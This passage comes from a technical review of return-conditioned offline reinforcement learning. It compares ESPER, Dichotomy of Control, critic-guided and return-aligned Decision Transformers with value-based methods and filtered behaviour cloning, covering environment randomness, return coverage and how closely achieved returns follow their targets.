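With only one action available, the policy cannot change its average return, which falls 0.99 short of the target of 1. The theorem's bound on this shortfall is 1.02, so the bound is nearly tight here.

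Given a choice between the safe action and the gamble, a policy conditioned on a target of 1 always gambles, because the safe action pays only 0.99. By asking for 0.01 more than the safe action pays, the user loses 0.98 on average. A target of 0.99 solves the problem, but the user has to know to ask for it.

In the last example, no target makes the policy reliably take the good action. The only returns in the data are 0 and 1, and conditioned on 0, the policy almost always takes the bad action. The good action's rarity exactly offsets its higher success rate, as in the milder version described earlier, so half of the successes in the data are lucky results of the bad action. The policy therefore takes each action half the time when conditioned on 1. This raises the average return from about 0.02 in the data to 0.5. The shortfall from the target is 0.5, close to the bound of 0.53.

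### Raising the threshold for success

Some systems define success as any return above a threshold. Russo analyses this as the use of a stand-in for the true objective. He compares it with the faithful label described earlier, which marks a trajectory as a success with probability equal to its scaled return. For the policy's next action in state s, he proves that

$$\frac{A(s, \tilde{\pi}_+)}{A(s, \pi_+)} = \sqrt{\frac{\tilde{I}(s)}{I(s)}} \times \mathrm{Corr}_{a \sim \beta}\big(A(s,a), \tilde{A}(s,a)\big)$$

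Quantities with tildes are computed with the threshold label. The left side compares how much conditioning on the threshold improves the true average return with how much conditioning on the faithful label improves it. The first factor on the right is the square root of the ratio of the two action-influences, and it is above 1 if the threshold separates the actions more sharply. The second factor is the correlation between the actions' true advantages and their advantages under the threshold label, and it is negative if the threshold tends to favour the worse actions.

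The formula follows from the earlier result that conditioning changes each action's probability in proportion to its relative advantage under the label. The average effect on the true return therefore depends on how the actions' advantages under the label vary with their advantages under the true return.

The choice between a sure return of 10 and a 1% chance of 100 illustrates both factors. If each action appears in half the data, the average return is 5.5.

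| Definition of success | Safe action chosen | Average return | Improvement relative to the faithful label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful label | 90.9% | 9.18 | 1 |
| Return of at least 10 | 99.0% | 9.91 | 1.20 |
| Return of at least 100 | 0% | 1.00 | −1.22 |

A threshold of 10 helps because the safe action always clears it and the gamble rarely does. The correlation is 1, and the labels separate the actions more sharply than the average returns do. A threshold of 100 separates them even more sharply, but the correlation is −1 and the average return falls below the behaviour policy's.

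Russo's own example has 100 slot machines, which the behaviour policy chooses with equal probability. Ninety-nine pay 0.5 on average, but most of their payouts are close to 0 or 1. The last machine averages 0.9, with payouts clustered around that value. As the threshold rises, the improvement in average payout first grows well beyond the improvement from the faithful label, then shrinks and turns negative.

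The payout distributions show why. The good machine pays more than 0.8 about 92% of the time, compared with about 30% for a typical volatile machine, so conditioning on a payout above 0.8 raises the good machine's share of choices from 1% to about 3%. Under the faithful label, its share is 1.8%. But the good machine pays more than 0.99 only 1.5% of the time, compared with about 6% for a volatile machine, so conditioning on a payout above 0.99 makes the policy choose the good machine less often than the behaviour policy did.

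The best threshold depends on how widely each action's returns vary, which the user of an offline dataset usually doesn't know.

### ESPER

Paster and colleagues propose a three-phase method called ESPER (environment-stochasticity-independent representations), which replaces each trajectory's return with the average return of trajectories that show similar behaviour.

In the first phase, a network sorts the trajectories into clusters. It has to satisfy two other networks with opposite effects on it. One predicts the agent's actions from the state and the cluster, and the clustering network's training rewards it for making these predictions accurate. The other predicts the next state from the history, the latest action and the cluster, and here the clustering network's training rewards it for making the predictions worse. For each step, the clustering network minimises

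$$-\beta_{\text{act}} \log p(a_t \mid s_t, I(\tau)) + \beta_{\text{adv}} \log p(s_{t+1} \mid s_0, a_0, \ldots, s_t, a_t, I(\tau))$$

where I(τ) is now the cluster and the two β coefficients set the balance. If one cluster held the winning gambles and another the losing ones, the cluster would give away the next state, and the second term would penalise that. Putting every trajectory into a single cluster would satisfy the second term, but the first term works against it, because one cluster would reveal nothing about the agent's behaviour.

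In the second phase, a network learns the average return of each cluster. In the third, the developer trains an ordinary return-conditioned policy with these averages in place of the actual returns. In the gambling task, ideal clusters group the trials by action, so every trial of the first gamble gets the label −2.5, including those that had a return of 1. Only the safe action then has the label 1, so a user who asks for a return of 1 gets the safe action every time.

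Paster and colleagues tested ESPER on this task and two games. In their version of Connect Four, the opponent plays perfectly except that it sometimes fails to block the rightmost column. Half the data come from a nearly optimal player, and the other half from a player that only drops pieces into the rightmost column. A win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. In 2048, a puzzle in which new tiles appear at random, the agent gets 1 for building a tile of 128 and 0 otherwise. The table shows each method's average return at its best target, over three training runs. CQL, the value-based method, does not take a target.

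| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The Decision Transformer's figure for Connect Four is doubtful, because Paster and colleagues also write that the return-conditioned agent never averaged more than 0.2 in that game. Their plain feedforward version scored 0.24. ESPER scores higher whichever figure is used.

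ESPER also followed a range of targets. In Connect Four it could win or lose as instructed, and in 2048 the user could set its success rate anywhere from 30% to 80%. The return-conditioned agent in 2048 did no better with all 5 million steps of data than with 5% of them, whereas ESPER came closer to its targets as the data grew, which fits the argument that luck is a different problem from a shortage of data. Paster and colleagues also trained several versions of ESPER with different settings on the gambling task. The versions whose clusters contained more information about the next state performed worse, as the theorem predicts.

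In a deterministic environment, the next state is predictable without the cluster, so only the first term matters and ideally each trajectory gets its own cluster. ESPER then reduces to ordinary return conditioning. On nine D4RL locomotion datasets, it averaged 64.2, against 62.7 for the Decision Transformer, but without one of the HalfCheetah datasets the Decision Transformer is slightly ahead.

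The method needs a network that can predict the environment reasonably well, because a network that predicts badly regardless of the cluster can't detect clusters that contain luck. Paster and colleagues also warn that training networks against each other is sensitive to settings, and that different runs can produce different clusters. They tested only returns as goals, and an average makes little sense for some other goals, such as a target image.

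Yang and colleagues add two objections. ESPER removes luck in the next state but not in the reward, which matters if the reward is random and is not reflected in the state. And because the policy is given only a cluster's average return, it blends clusters that have the same average, however different their behaviour. *Critic-Guided Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes a third problem, that the return-to-go at run time may not match the labels used in training. If the user asks for an average of 50 and the agent collects 30 early on by luck, the subtraction rule lowers the target to 20, although the behaviour that averages 50 may still be expected to earn another 40.

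### Dichotomy of Control

Yang and colleagues take their title from the Stoic distinction between what one can control and what one cannot. Their method conditions the policy on a learned code z, a list of numbers that an encoder network computes from the trajectory. The code should describe the agent's future behaviour but contain no information about future luck. They express this as two constraints at every step:

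$$\mathrm{MI}(r_t; z \mid \tau_{0:t-1}, s_t, a_t) = 0, \qquad \mathrm{MI}(s_{t+1}; z \mid \tau_{0:t-1}, s_t, a_t) = 0$$

Here τ₀:ₜ₋₁ is the history before step t, and MI is *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another and is zero only if the two are independent. Given the history, the state and the action, the code must not help predict the reward or the next state. The first constraint covers the random rewards that ESPER leaves out.

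Earlier methods also used learned codes, but they limited the total amount of information about the future, without distinguishing the agent's behaviour from luck. Yang and colleagues call this a "lose-lose" trade-off, because a strict limit removes information the policy needs to learn distinct ways of acting, while a loose one keeps information about luck.

In practice, the constraints become a penalty on the encoder. Another network learns to distinguish the reward and next state that actually followed from random ones, given the code. The more the code helps it do this, the larger the penalty.

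At run time, the program draws many candidate codes, estimates the average return for each with another network, V(z), and conditions the policy on the code with the highest estimate. The user does not specify a return. In principle, the method could target a particular average return by choosing a code whose estimate is close to it, but Yang and colleagues always choose the highest.

They prove that V(z) equals the true average return of the policy conditioned on z, for any code z that occurs in the data, if three conditions hold. The code must satisfy the constraints exactly, the networks must fit the data perfectly, and rewards and transitions must have the same probabilities in the data as in the environment. The last condition fails if someone has removed the unsuccessful trajectories from the dataset. The gamble then always wins in the data, and no label computed from the data can reveal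 the missing losses.

The first test used the task in which the good action is rare in the training data and no choice of target helps. The good action's success rate ranged from 50% to 90%. At every rate, return conditioning chose the two actions equally often. After training on 1,000 trials, Dichotomy of Control almost always chose the better one.

On FrozenLake, Yang and colleagues collected only 100 trajectories from a trained agent and varied both the slipperiness and the share of random actions in the data. With 30% random actions, Dichotomy of Control and the Decision Transformer performed similarly. With 50%, Dichotomy of Control did better at every level of slipperiness. With 70%, the Decision Transformer was hardly better than plain imitation, while Dichotomy of Control still did reasonably well. So randomness in the environment did not hurt return conditioning much when the behaviour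 policy was good, because most successful trajectories in such data contain sensible actions, and a model that imitates them does well even if some of the successes were lucky.

Yang and colleagues also added noise to the actions in simulated robot tasks and to the rewards in a maze. Their method generally beat the Decision Transformer, with larger gains on harder tasks such as controlling a simulated humanoid. But a code that merely limited total information often did nearly as well as their method when the limit was well tuned.

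### A critic that estimates averages

Wang and colleagues keep the return labels and change the training loss. Their Critic-Guided Decision Transformer first trains a *critic*, a network that predicts the mean μ and spread σ of the returns that follow each action in a given history. The critic learns from the actual returns in the data, without dynamic programming, so μ estimates the behaviour policy's average return after that action.

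The policy then trains on the sum of two losses. One is the usual imitation error. For the other, the policy proposes an action for a state and a return R from the data, the critic evaluates the proposal, and the loss grows with the square of

$$u = \frac{R - \mu}{\sigma}$$

This pushes the policy towards actions whose *average* return is close to the label, even if the trajectory that supplied the label was lucky. A setting controls whether shortfalls or overshoots count for more. The imitation error stays in the sum because the critic may overrate actions absent from the data.

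Wang and colleagues' method and Dichotomy of Control both came close to the best possible average on the task with a rare good action when trained on 10,000 trials, while the Decision Transformer did not. This is the only random environment Wang and colleagues tested. Their other experiments use D4RL, where their method scored a total of 741.5 over nine locomotion datasets, compared with 699.2 for their own Decision Transformer. About 70% of that gain came from a single Hopper dataset. The method's returns also followed the requested values more closely than the Decision Transformer's did. Since the locomotion tasks are deterministic, these gains are not evidence that the method copes with luck.

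The formula for u suggests that it may not always do so. Take the sure 10 and the 1% chance of 100 again. An accurate critic gives the gamble a mean of 1 and a spread of about 10, and the safe action a mean of 10 and a spread near zero. If the label is 100, the gamble's mean is about 10 of its spreads below the label, while the safe action's mean is many more of its own spreads below. The loss therefore favours the gamble, although its mean is further from 100. With a label of 10, the loss correctly favours the safe action. Both actions in Wang and colleagues' task have the same spread, so the test could not expose this problem.

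A setting in the critic's training gives more weight either to trajectories that did better than predicted or to those that did worse. Wang and colleagues intend it for datasets that mix good and bad behaviour. In a random environment, giving more weight to the better trajectories would raise the critic's estimates most for actions with highly variable returns, and the policy would again depend on luck.

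## Targets the data rarely reach

In a deterministic environment, a perfect learner with unlimited data achieves any target that the behaviour policy sometimes reaches from every starting state. But real datasets are finite. If one trajectory in a million earns a return of 90, a dataset of 10,000 trajectories probably contains no such trajectory, and a network given 90 as its target has to generalise from trajectories with other returns.

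Return coverage, the probability that the behaviour policy earns the target return, can be tiny even if every action on the way to the target is common. Suppose a task has 20 steps and the behaviour policy picks the right action half the time at each one. The data then contain thousands of examples of each right action, but only about one trajectory in a million gets all 20 right.

### How the error grows as coverage falls

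Brandfonbrener and colleagues quantify this in their Theorem 2. It compares the policy π_f that a perfect learner would have when conditioned on the requests f(s) with the policy π̂_f of a network that has learned from real data:

$$J(\pi_f) - J(\hat{\pi}_f) \le \frac{C H^2}{\alpha}\sqrt{2L}$$

As in Theorem 1, J is the average return and H is the number of steps. L is the network's expected loss, which is the KL divergence between the true and the learned action probabilities, averaged over the states and returns that the behaviour policy produces. C is the largest ratio, over all states, between how often π_f visits a state and how often the behaviour policy does. Here the behaviour policy must earn f(s) with probability at least α, the return coverage, from every state s and not just from the start.

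In a deterministic environment π_f earns exactly its target, so the left side is the trained network's average shortfall. Coverage appears in the denominator because training averages the network's errors over all the returns in the data. If 1% of trajectories earn the target, a network can predict their actions badly and still have a low loss. A low loss on held-out data is therefore weak evidence that the network can reach a target that is rare in the data.

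To find out how many trajectories are enough, Brandfonbrener and colleagues bound the loss itself. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$J(\pi_f) - J(\hat{\pi}_f) \le O\left(\frac{C H^2}{\alpha}\left[\sqrt{\epsilon_{\text{approx}}} + \sqrt{c}\,\sqrt[4]{\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}}\,\right]\right)$$

where N is the size of the dataset, |Π| is the number of different policies the network could represent (the theorem assumes it is finite), c limits how far apart its log-probabilities can be, and ε_approx is the smallest loss any of those policies could reach. The fourth root arises because the loss approaches its minimum at a rate of 1/√N, and the error in the policy depends on the square root of the loss.

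If ε_approx is zero and a target becomes ten times rarer, keeping the same guarantee requires a loss 100 times lower, which under the bound takes 10,000 times as much data. That is a worst case, and Brandfonbrener and colleagues don't know whether the fourth-root dependence on dataset size is necessary. The bound also allows for generalisation, because a small, well-structured class of policies can learn about high returns from low-return trajectories.

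*How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (2025) gives a simpler count of the trajectories needed before the best return available under the behaviour policy appears in the data at every state and step. If a trajectory has probability at least p of passing through any given state and earning the best return from there, roughly log(SH/δ)/p trajectories are enough, where S is the number of states. With p = 1/1,000, SH = 1,000 and δ = 5%, that is about 9,900 trajectories.

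### The four-state example

Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a deterministic task where p shrinks exponentially with episode length. The agent starts in s1, where action a1 leads to s2 and action a2 leads to s3, and the behaviour policy picks each action half the time. In both s2 and s3, the agent can keep taking a rewarding action for the rest of the episode, but after one wrong action it earns nothing more.

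| First action | Leads to | Reward per step there | How often the behaviour policy takes the rewarding action |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | s2 | 1 | 10% |
| a2 | s3 | 0.5 | 50% |

With 20 steps, the best possible return is 19 through s2 and 9.5 through s3, so a1 is the right first action. But the data mostly favour the wrong one. Earning one point requires one rewarding action in s2, which has a probability of 10%, but two in s3, which have a combined probability of 50% × 50% = 25%. Each extra point in the target therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the wrong first action by 2.5.

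| Target | How often it occurs in the data | First action the target favours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 1 in 10 | a2 |
| 5 | About 1 in 4,000 | a2, by more than 50 to 1 |
| 9 | About 1 in a million | a2, by more than 2,000 to 1 |
| Above 10 | At most 1 in 10 billion | a1 |

Only a target above H/2 makes a1 the better bet, because s3 can't yield that much. The behaviour policy reaches such a target with probability at most 10^(−H/2), which is one in ten billion when H is 20. (A target of 0 also favours a1, since most trajectories through s2 earn nothing. The policy then goes to s2 and declines the reward.)

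Brandfonbrener and colleagues conclude that any target that improves on the behaviour policy needs exponentially many trajectories. This is right about the first action but too strong about the return. The environment is deterministic, so with enough data a model conditioned on a return of 1 achieves exactly 1, while the behaviour policy averages about 0.3. That model meets its target but is far from optimal, and achieving a return of 19 does require exponentially many trajectories.

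Dynamic programming can work without a trajectory whose return is 19, as long as the data contain two transitions: a1 leading from s1 to s2, and a1 in s2 giving a reward of 1 and leaving the agent in s2. About one trajectory in 20 contains the second transition, so 100 trajectories almost certainly include it. Working backwards, the method computes a value for s2 of 1 with one step left, 2 with two steps left and 19 with nineteen. This is higher than the 9.5 for s3, so it picks a1 in s1.

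The bound that Brandfonbrener and colleagues quote for a value-based method depends on how much more often the best policy takes an action in a state than the behaviour policy does. The best policy takes a1 in s2 nineteen times per episode, and the behaviour policy takes it about once in 18 episodes, so the ratio is roughly 340. This ratio grows in proportion to the length of the episode, not exponentially.

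In exchange, value-based methods need other assumptions. The network must be able to represent the result of every backward update, which is hard to check, whereas a return-conditioned network only has to be able to fit the action frequencies. The proven error bound for the computationally efficient version of the value-based algorithm also shrinks with the fifth root of the amount of data, slightly slower than the fourth root for conditioning.

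### Same walks, different rewards

To test whether neural networks overcome the problem by generalising, Brandfonbrener and colleagues simulated a point moving in a plane with a goal region in the centre. The data were 100 trajectories of 400 steps each, from a random walk that drifts towards the top right. They used three reward functions, so that the same sort of behaviour gave very different return coverage.

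| Reward function | Rewards | Result for return-conditioned models |
|---|---|---|
| Ring of fire | 1 in the goal region, −1 in a ring around it, 0 elsewhere | Never achieved a positive return |
| Sparse | 1 in the goal region, 0 elsewhere | Did poorly, though the problem was less extreme |
| Dense | 1 in the goal region, falling gradually with distance | Did well, but not as well as the best value-based method |

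The models were the Decision Transformer and the plain RvS network. The baselines were ordinary behaviour cloning, filtered behaviour cloning, and two value-based methods, implicit Q-learning (IQL) and TD3+BC. IQL avoids evaluating actions absent from the data, and TD3+BC adds an imitation penalty to TD3, a standard algorithm.

The ring covers a larger area than the goal, so a random walk that finds the goal usually spends more time in the ring and ends with a negative return. A walk that never goes near the goal gets 0, which is a higher return. The trajectories that contain information about where the goal lies are therefore usually labelled with poor returns. With the sparse reward, any positive return at least proves that the walk reached the goal. With the dense reward, every label contains some information about distance, and the networks could generalise from that.

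The choice of target doesn't explain the failures, because the experimenters tried six targets for the Decision Transformer, from 0 to 300, and reported the best result. With the dense reward, TD3+BC was prone to unstable training because the walks left parts of the plane unvisited.

### AntMaze, HalfCheetah and Pen

Brandfonbrener and colleagues then ran the same six algorithms on nine D4RL datasets, three for each of three tasks. In AntMaze a four-legged robot walks through a maze, HalfCheetah is the two-legged runner, and in Pen a robotic hand turns a pen. None of these tasks has random dynamics, but the value-based methods still did best on most of the datasets.

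The gap was widest on AntMaze, and return-conditioned models could fail badly in the larger mazes. The behaviour policy there is highly random, so few single trajectories show the whole route, and good performance depends on joining parts of different trajectories.

In *When should we prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Bhargava, Chitnis and colleagues (2023) give comparable figures for HalfCheetah and two other simulated robots, Hopper and Walker. They trained the Decision Transformer, CQL and plain behaviour cloning five times on each of three kinds of data. "Medium" data come from one partly trained policy. "Medium-replay" data include everything that policy did while it was still learning. "Medium-expert" data add expert trajectories to the medium ones.

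| Data | HalfCheetah: Decision Transformer | HalfCheetah: CQL | Three robots: Decision Transformer | Three robots: CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-expert | 91.7 | 95.0 | 103.6 | 105.4 |
| Medium | 42.6 | 47.0 | 63.7 | 67.1 |
| Medium-replay | 37.1 | 46.1 | 65.2 | 78.4 |

The Decision Transformer nearly matches CQL when the data include many expert trajectories, but it trails by 13 points on the replay data. Return coverage predicts this pattern, though there is also more to gain on the replay data from joining good parts of bad trajectories, which CQL can do.

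On Pen the ranking depended on the size of the dataset. On a dataset of only 25 trajectories from a human operator, return-conditioned models did well and TD3+BC was highly unstable. IQL was steadier and did about as well as the conditioned models overall, though the Decision Transformer beat it, perhaps by taking the history into account. With 5,000 expert trajectories, the value-based methods recovered. Brandfonbrener and colleagues explain that the human data cover high returns well because the operator was competent, but cover states poorly because 25 trajectories leave most situations unseen, which gives a value-based method many chances to overrate unfamiliar actions.

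It's less clear that the target itself helped. In Bhargava and colleagues' runs on the same human data, plain behaviour cloning scored 85.7, the Decision Transformer 78.4 and CQL 72.5. The spread between runs was 4 to 7 points for the top two methods, so their order is uncertain, but imitation without a target was at least competitive.

### When conditioning beats value-based learning

Return conditioning held up far better than CQL when Bhargava and colleagues moved all of a trajectory's reward to its last step, keeping the states, actions and total returns the same. Averaged over the nine locomotion datasets, CQL's score fell from 83.6 to 40.8, while the Decision Transformer's went from 77.5 to 76.6. CQL has to pass that single reward back through as many as 1,000 steps, whereas the Decision Transformer gets the total as an input at every step, so the timing of the reward hardly matters.

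This test is somewhat unfair to CQL because the change makes the final reward depend on the whole episode, while value-based methods assume that it depends only on the current state and action. Bhargava and colleagues acknowledge this and add Maze2D, a maze task whose sparse reward does not break the assumption. CQL scored 19.9 there and the Decision Transformer 6.7, although the maze also favors methods that can join parts of different trajectories.

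The Decision Transformer has a clearer advantage on Robomimic, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm. With data from agents at various stages of training and a reward only for success, it succeeded in 88% of attempts at two tasks, lifting a cube and moving a can, compared with 30% for CQL and 57% for plain behaviour cloning.

Those figures don't separate the effect of the target from that of the network, so Bhargava and colleagues also trained the same transformer without a target. On both tasks the model received only the current step, so earlier steps could not affect the results either.

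| Data | Transformer without a target | Transformer with a target |
|---|---|---|
| Cube, machine-generated | 78% | 96% |
| Can, machine-generated | 49% | 93% |
| Cube, skilled human | 100% | 100% |
| Can, skilled human | 95% | 96% |

Conditioning on the target nearly doubled the success rate on the can task when the data mixed good and bad behaviour. It didn't help with the human data, because every human demonstration succeeded and had the same label, so the network could learn nothing from the label. On human data overall, plain behaviour cloning with a small feedforward network beat both alternatives.

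Bhargava and colleagues also varied how much of the data each method was trained on, adding trajectories in order of return, starting with the highest. CQL reached its best score with about the top 5% of trajectories, and the Decision Transformer with about the top 20%. Adding lower-return trajectories sometimes lowered CQL's score but never the Decision Transformer's. Adding an equal amount of data from a random policy lowered each method's score by less than 10%, though CQL's results varied much more from task to task.

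Behaviour cloning performed best when trained on a small subset of trajectories filtered for high return, and deteriorated sharply as more of the data was included. But the main comparisons all trained it on the whole dataset.

### What filtering can do without a target

Omori, Dong and Ross (2025), in *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, repeated the sparse-reward experiments with filtered behaviour cloning added. For locomotion they kept the 10% of trajectories with the highest returns, and for the robot arm they kept the successes. They also trained a Decision Transformer on the filtered data. These are the locomotion scores, each averaged over three robots and five training runs:

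| Data | Plain behaviour cloning | Decision Transformer | Filtered behaviour cloning | Filtered Decision Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 53.9 | 63.1 | 60.8 | 60.2 |
| Medium-replay | 14.6 | 58.8 | 69.4 | 60.5 |
| Medium-expert | 47.7 | 104.3 | 104.6 | 98.0 |
| All nine datasets | 38.7 | 75.4 | 78.2 | 72.9 |

Filtered behaviour cloning performed better on seven of the nine datasets, with about half the parameters and a third of the training time. On the robot arm, it succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 86% for the Decision Transformer.

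The margins are too small to show that filtering is better. Filtering leads by 2.8 points overall, but the typical spread between runs is about 6. Bhargava and colleagues got 76.6 from the Decision Transformer with the same settings, which would reduce the lead to 1.6. On the robot arm, their score of 88% leaves hardly any gap. The result still weakens the earlier case for conditioning in sparse-reward tasks, because nearly all of conditioning's advantage over plain behaviour cloning is available without a target.

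When the return is either 0 or 1, conditioning on 1 means imitating the successful trajectories, and filtered behaviour cloning does the same by discarding the failures. With unlimited data and perfect learners, the two methods produce the same policy, so everything Russo proves about success conditioning applies to both. Omori and colleagues similarly argue that the network uses the target only to identify which trajectories were good. They suggest overfitting and poor credit assignment as possible reasons why the transformer did slightly worse.

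Filtering has the same trouble with rare returns. In the four-state example, a filter that keeps only trajectories earning at least 1 point retains 17.5% of them, and 71% of those start with the wrong action. A stricter filter raises that share. Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove bounds for filtered behaviour cloning that have essentially the same form as those for conditioning, with the chance of exceeding the cut-off replacing the chance of hitting the target.

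### What low-return trajectories can teach

The bounds are based on different amounts of data. If the filter keeps a fraction ρ of N trajectories, a network trained on the filtered data learns from ρN trajectories, while a return-conditioned network learns from all N. The low-return trajectories can still be useful. If a robot walks well for 300 steps and then falls, those steps show how to keep its balance. But the conditioned network has to learn how to behave for every return, not only high ones, which may take a larger network and offset some of the benefit of the extra data.

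One of the two datasets where the Decision Transformer won in Omori and colleagues' experiments looks like a case of this. On the medium data for Hopper, a one-legged robot, it scored 73.4 and filtered behaviour cloning scored 61.1. Plain behaviour cloning scored 64.4, so the filter didn't help. The Decision Transformer's score dropped to 63.2 when trained only on the filtered data. All of these trajectories come from a single policy, so the ones with low returns probably contain much the same skills as the others, and the filter discards 90% of the examples for little gain in quality. The spread between runs was 6 to 12 points, so this is suggestive at best. The other win, on HalfCheetah's medium-expert data, was by less than a point.

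Filtering is also a poor option when the dataset is tiny. Ten per cent of the 25 human trajectories for Pen is two or three, and a network trained on so few will do badly in any state they didn't visit.

Filtering the data by return produces only one policy. A developer who wants a computer opponent of medium strength can train on only the trajectories with medium returns, but has to repeat this for every level of play. A return-conditioned model offers all levels at once and can share what it learns between them. The comparisons with filtering don't measure this benefit, because they score each method only on how high a return it gets.

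Omori and colleagues doubt that the Decision Transformer is ever preferable for robot tasks with simple numerical inputs. They tested only sparse rewards and rely on earlier papers for dense ones. Emmons and colleagues compared filtered behaviour cloning with the Decision Transformer on the original dense rewards and found their scores less than a point apart.

Newer variants do better than the original Decision Transformer. *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026) feeds the return-to-go into the transformer separately instead of including it in the token sequence. On the nine locomotion datasets with dense rewards, it averages 82.6, compared with 76.2 for the Decision Transformer, 77.0 for IQL and 80.6 for CQL. More than half of the gain over the Decision Transformer comes from Hopper's medium data, where the score rises from 67.6 to 99.4.

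*Trust Guided Decision Transformer* (2026) reports almost the same increase on that dataset, from 67.6 to 96.8, after adding a learned critic to the Decision Transformer. Changing how the target enters the network raised the score about as much without the critic's value estimates, which conditioning alone lacks, so low return coverage can't be the whole reason for the original model's poor score there. The comparison in *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* includes plain behaviour cloning, which scores 52.6, but not filtered behaviour cloning, so it doesn't show whether the improved models now outperform cloning with a good filter.

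## Whether behaviour changes when the target changes

Filtered behaviour cloning produces a single policy, whereas Chen and colleagues present the return token as a way to choose which level of skill to reproduce from the data. To test this, an experimenter trains a model once, runs it at many target returns and plots the achieved return against the target. A model that achieves every target puts all the points on the diagonal, and one that ignores its target produces a flat line. A line parallel to the diagonal means the model responds fully to changes in the target but always misses by the same amount.

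The fairest test uses targets within the range of returns in the training data, because the model has usually been trained on trajectories with similar returns. Chen and colleagues reported that achieved returns followed such targets closely, but later measurements showed much larger gaps between the two.

### How far the Decision Transformer misses

Tanaka and colleagues ran the Decision Transformer on twelve D4RL datasets, three for each of four simulated robots: HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker and Ant. For each dataset they chose seven equally spaced targets, from the 5th to the 95th percentile of trajectory returns. They rescaled returns so that the lowest target was 0 and the highest was 100, and averaged the absolute gap between target and achieved return over 100 episodes per target and three training runs.

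A model that always earned exactly 50 on this scale would have an average error of 28.6 without using its target. The table compares the Decision Transformer with Tanaka and colleagues' repaired version, the Return-Aligned Decision Transformer (RADT). Each figure in the first three rows is an average over the four robots.

| Data | Decision Transformer | RADT |
|---|---|---|
| Medium-replay | 12.7 | 3.4 |
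| Medium-expert | 17.3 | 8.9 |
| Medium | 28.5 | 20.0 |
| All twelve datasets | 19.5 | 10.8 |

On the medium data, the Decision Transformer did no better than the hypothetical model that always earns 50. On Ant's medium-replay data, the Decision Transformer's achieved return hardly changed with the target.

In these results, the Decision Transformer's error on HalfCheetah was 7.2 on the medium-replay dataset, 17.0 on medium-expert and 36.9 on medium. This variation partly settles the dispute over HalfCheetah, because Chen and colleagues could see a close match on one dataset while Yang and Zhang saw almost no response on another.

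### Why training can leave the target unused

Training only minimises the error in predicting recorded actions, so a network learns to use the target only as far as the target helps with those predictions. For a network that outputs action probabilities, the largest possible reduction in the average loss is the mutual information

$$\mathrm{MI}(a_t; \hat{R}_t \mid h_t)$$

where h_t is the history up to and including the current state. If the history already reveals nearly everything that the return says about the next action, this quantity is close to zero, and a network can ignore the target at almost no cost.

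Suppose half the trajectories in a dataset come from a strong player, who makes the right choice 80% of the time, and half from a weak player, who makes it 20% of the time. The return is the number of right choices in a long game. Before the first move, a high return shows that the strong player is playing, which lowers the expected loss in predicting that move from 0.69 to 0.50. After ten moves, eight of them right, the history alone makes the strong player 4,096 times as likely as the weak one, and the return adds very little information. In a locomotion task, a single state may be enough to identify the kind of trajectory, since a state in which the robot is already running at full speed probably comes from an expert.

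The target is even less useful if all the data come from one policy, as in the medium datasets. Returns then vary less with skill and more by chance, so they are little help in predicting the next action. Tanaka and colleagues attribute the poor results on the medium data for Ant and HalfCheetah to the extremely lopsided distribution of returns. They also suspect that flat curves arise when a model overfits to the most common returns in its data.

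Ignoring the target has a larger effect at run time, because the history then consists of the model's own actions. A network might learn to recognise the two players from their moves but not to use the target. Its first move would be right half the time. If its first two moves were wrong, the history would make the weak player 16 times as likely as the strong one, and the probability that the third move is right would drop to 24%. After two right moves it would be 76%. Early moves make later moves of the same kind more likely, so each game tends to resemble one player or the other, whatever return the user asked for.

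*Shaking the Foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) analyses this kind of mistake in sequence models generally. A recorded action is evidence about whoever took it, including what that person knew and the model cannot see, but an action the model selected itself gives it no such evidence. Ortega and colleagues call the false inferences a model makes from its own actions "auto-suggestive delusions". They argue that a model should treat its actions as interventions, which means it can draw conclusions from how the environment responds but not from the fact that it chose the action.

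A return target can supply the missing information by indicating which player the model should imitate. In a deterministic environment, a perfect learner would reach any target that the data covers well enough, even after a poor start. But few trajectories in the data combine a weak-looking start with a high return, so a real network can respond wrongly to that combination and still have a low training loss. The alignment experiments fit this account but don't test it directly. For example, they don't measure whether the response to the target weakens as the history grows longer.

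### Separating the return from the other inputs

Tanaka and colleagues attribute the target's weak effect on behaviour to the transformer's attention mechanism. When the network updates the token for the current state, it averages information from the tokens in view, using weights that add up to 1. Weight on states and actions therefore leaves less for returns. In a Decision Transformer trained on Ant's medium-replay data, the first layer put most of the weight on state tokens and very little on return tokens. When this model was run, the return-to-go fell in an almost straight line and ended far below zero at every target, so the model did not slow down as it used up the requested return.

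RADT takes the returns out of the main sequence and brings them back in at two points. Each layer first applies ordinary attention to the states and actions alone. In the next step, which Tanaka and colleagues call the sequence return aligner, every state or action token x_i attends to the returns-to-go and nothing else. The weights still add up to 1, but the network now has to spend all of them on returns. The result, z_i, goes back into the token as

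$$x_i' = (1 + \lambda_i) \otimes z_i + x_i$$

where ⊗ multiplies the vectors entry by entry and the network computes λ_i from z_i and x_i. This lets it adjust how strongly the returns count.

The other component, the stepwise return aligner, follows each part of the layer. It normalises a token to a standard scale and then applies

$$x_j' = (1 + \gamma_j) \otimes \mathrm{LayerNorm}(x_j) + \beta_j$$

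where small networks compute γ_j and β_j from the return-to-go at the same time step. The target thus multiplies the internal signals, much as in the designs that Srivastava's and Kumar's groups adopted in 2019 after similar trouble.

On the robots' medium-replay data, the full model cut the Decision Transformer's error by between 50% and 85%. Removing the stepwise aligner increased the error more than removing the sequence aligner did. On Hopper, the error was 93% of the Decision Transformer's without the stepwise aligner, 59% without the sequence aligner, and 36% with both.

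Tanaka and colleagues also tested four Atari games, with ten episodes per target.

| Game | Decision Transformer | RADT |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 21.8 | 11.9 |
| Pong | 20.4 | 10.4 |
| Seaquest | 42.5 | 21.0 |
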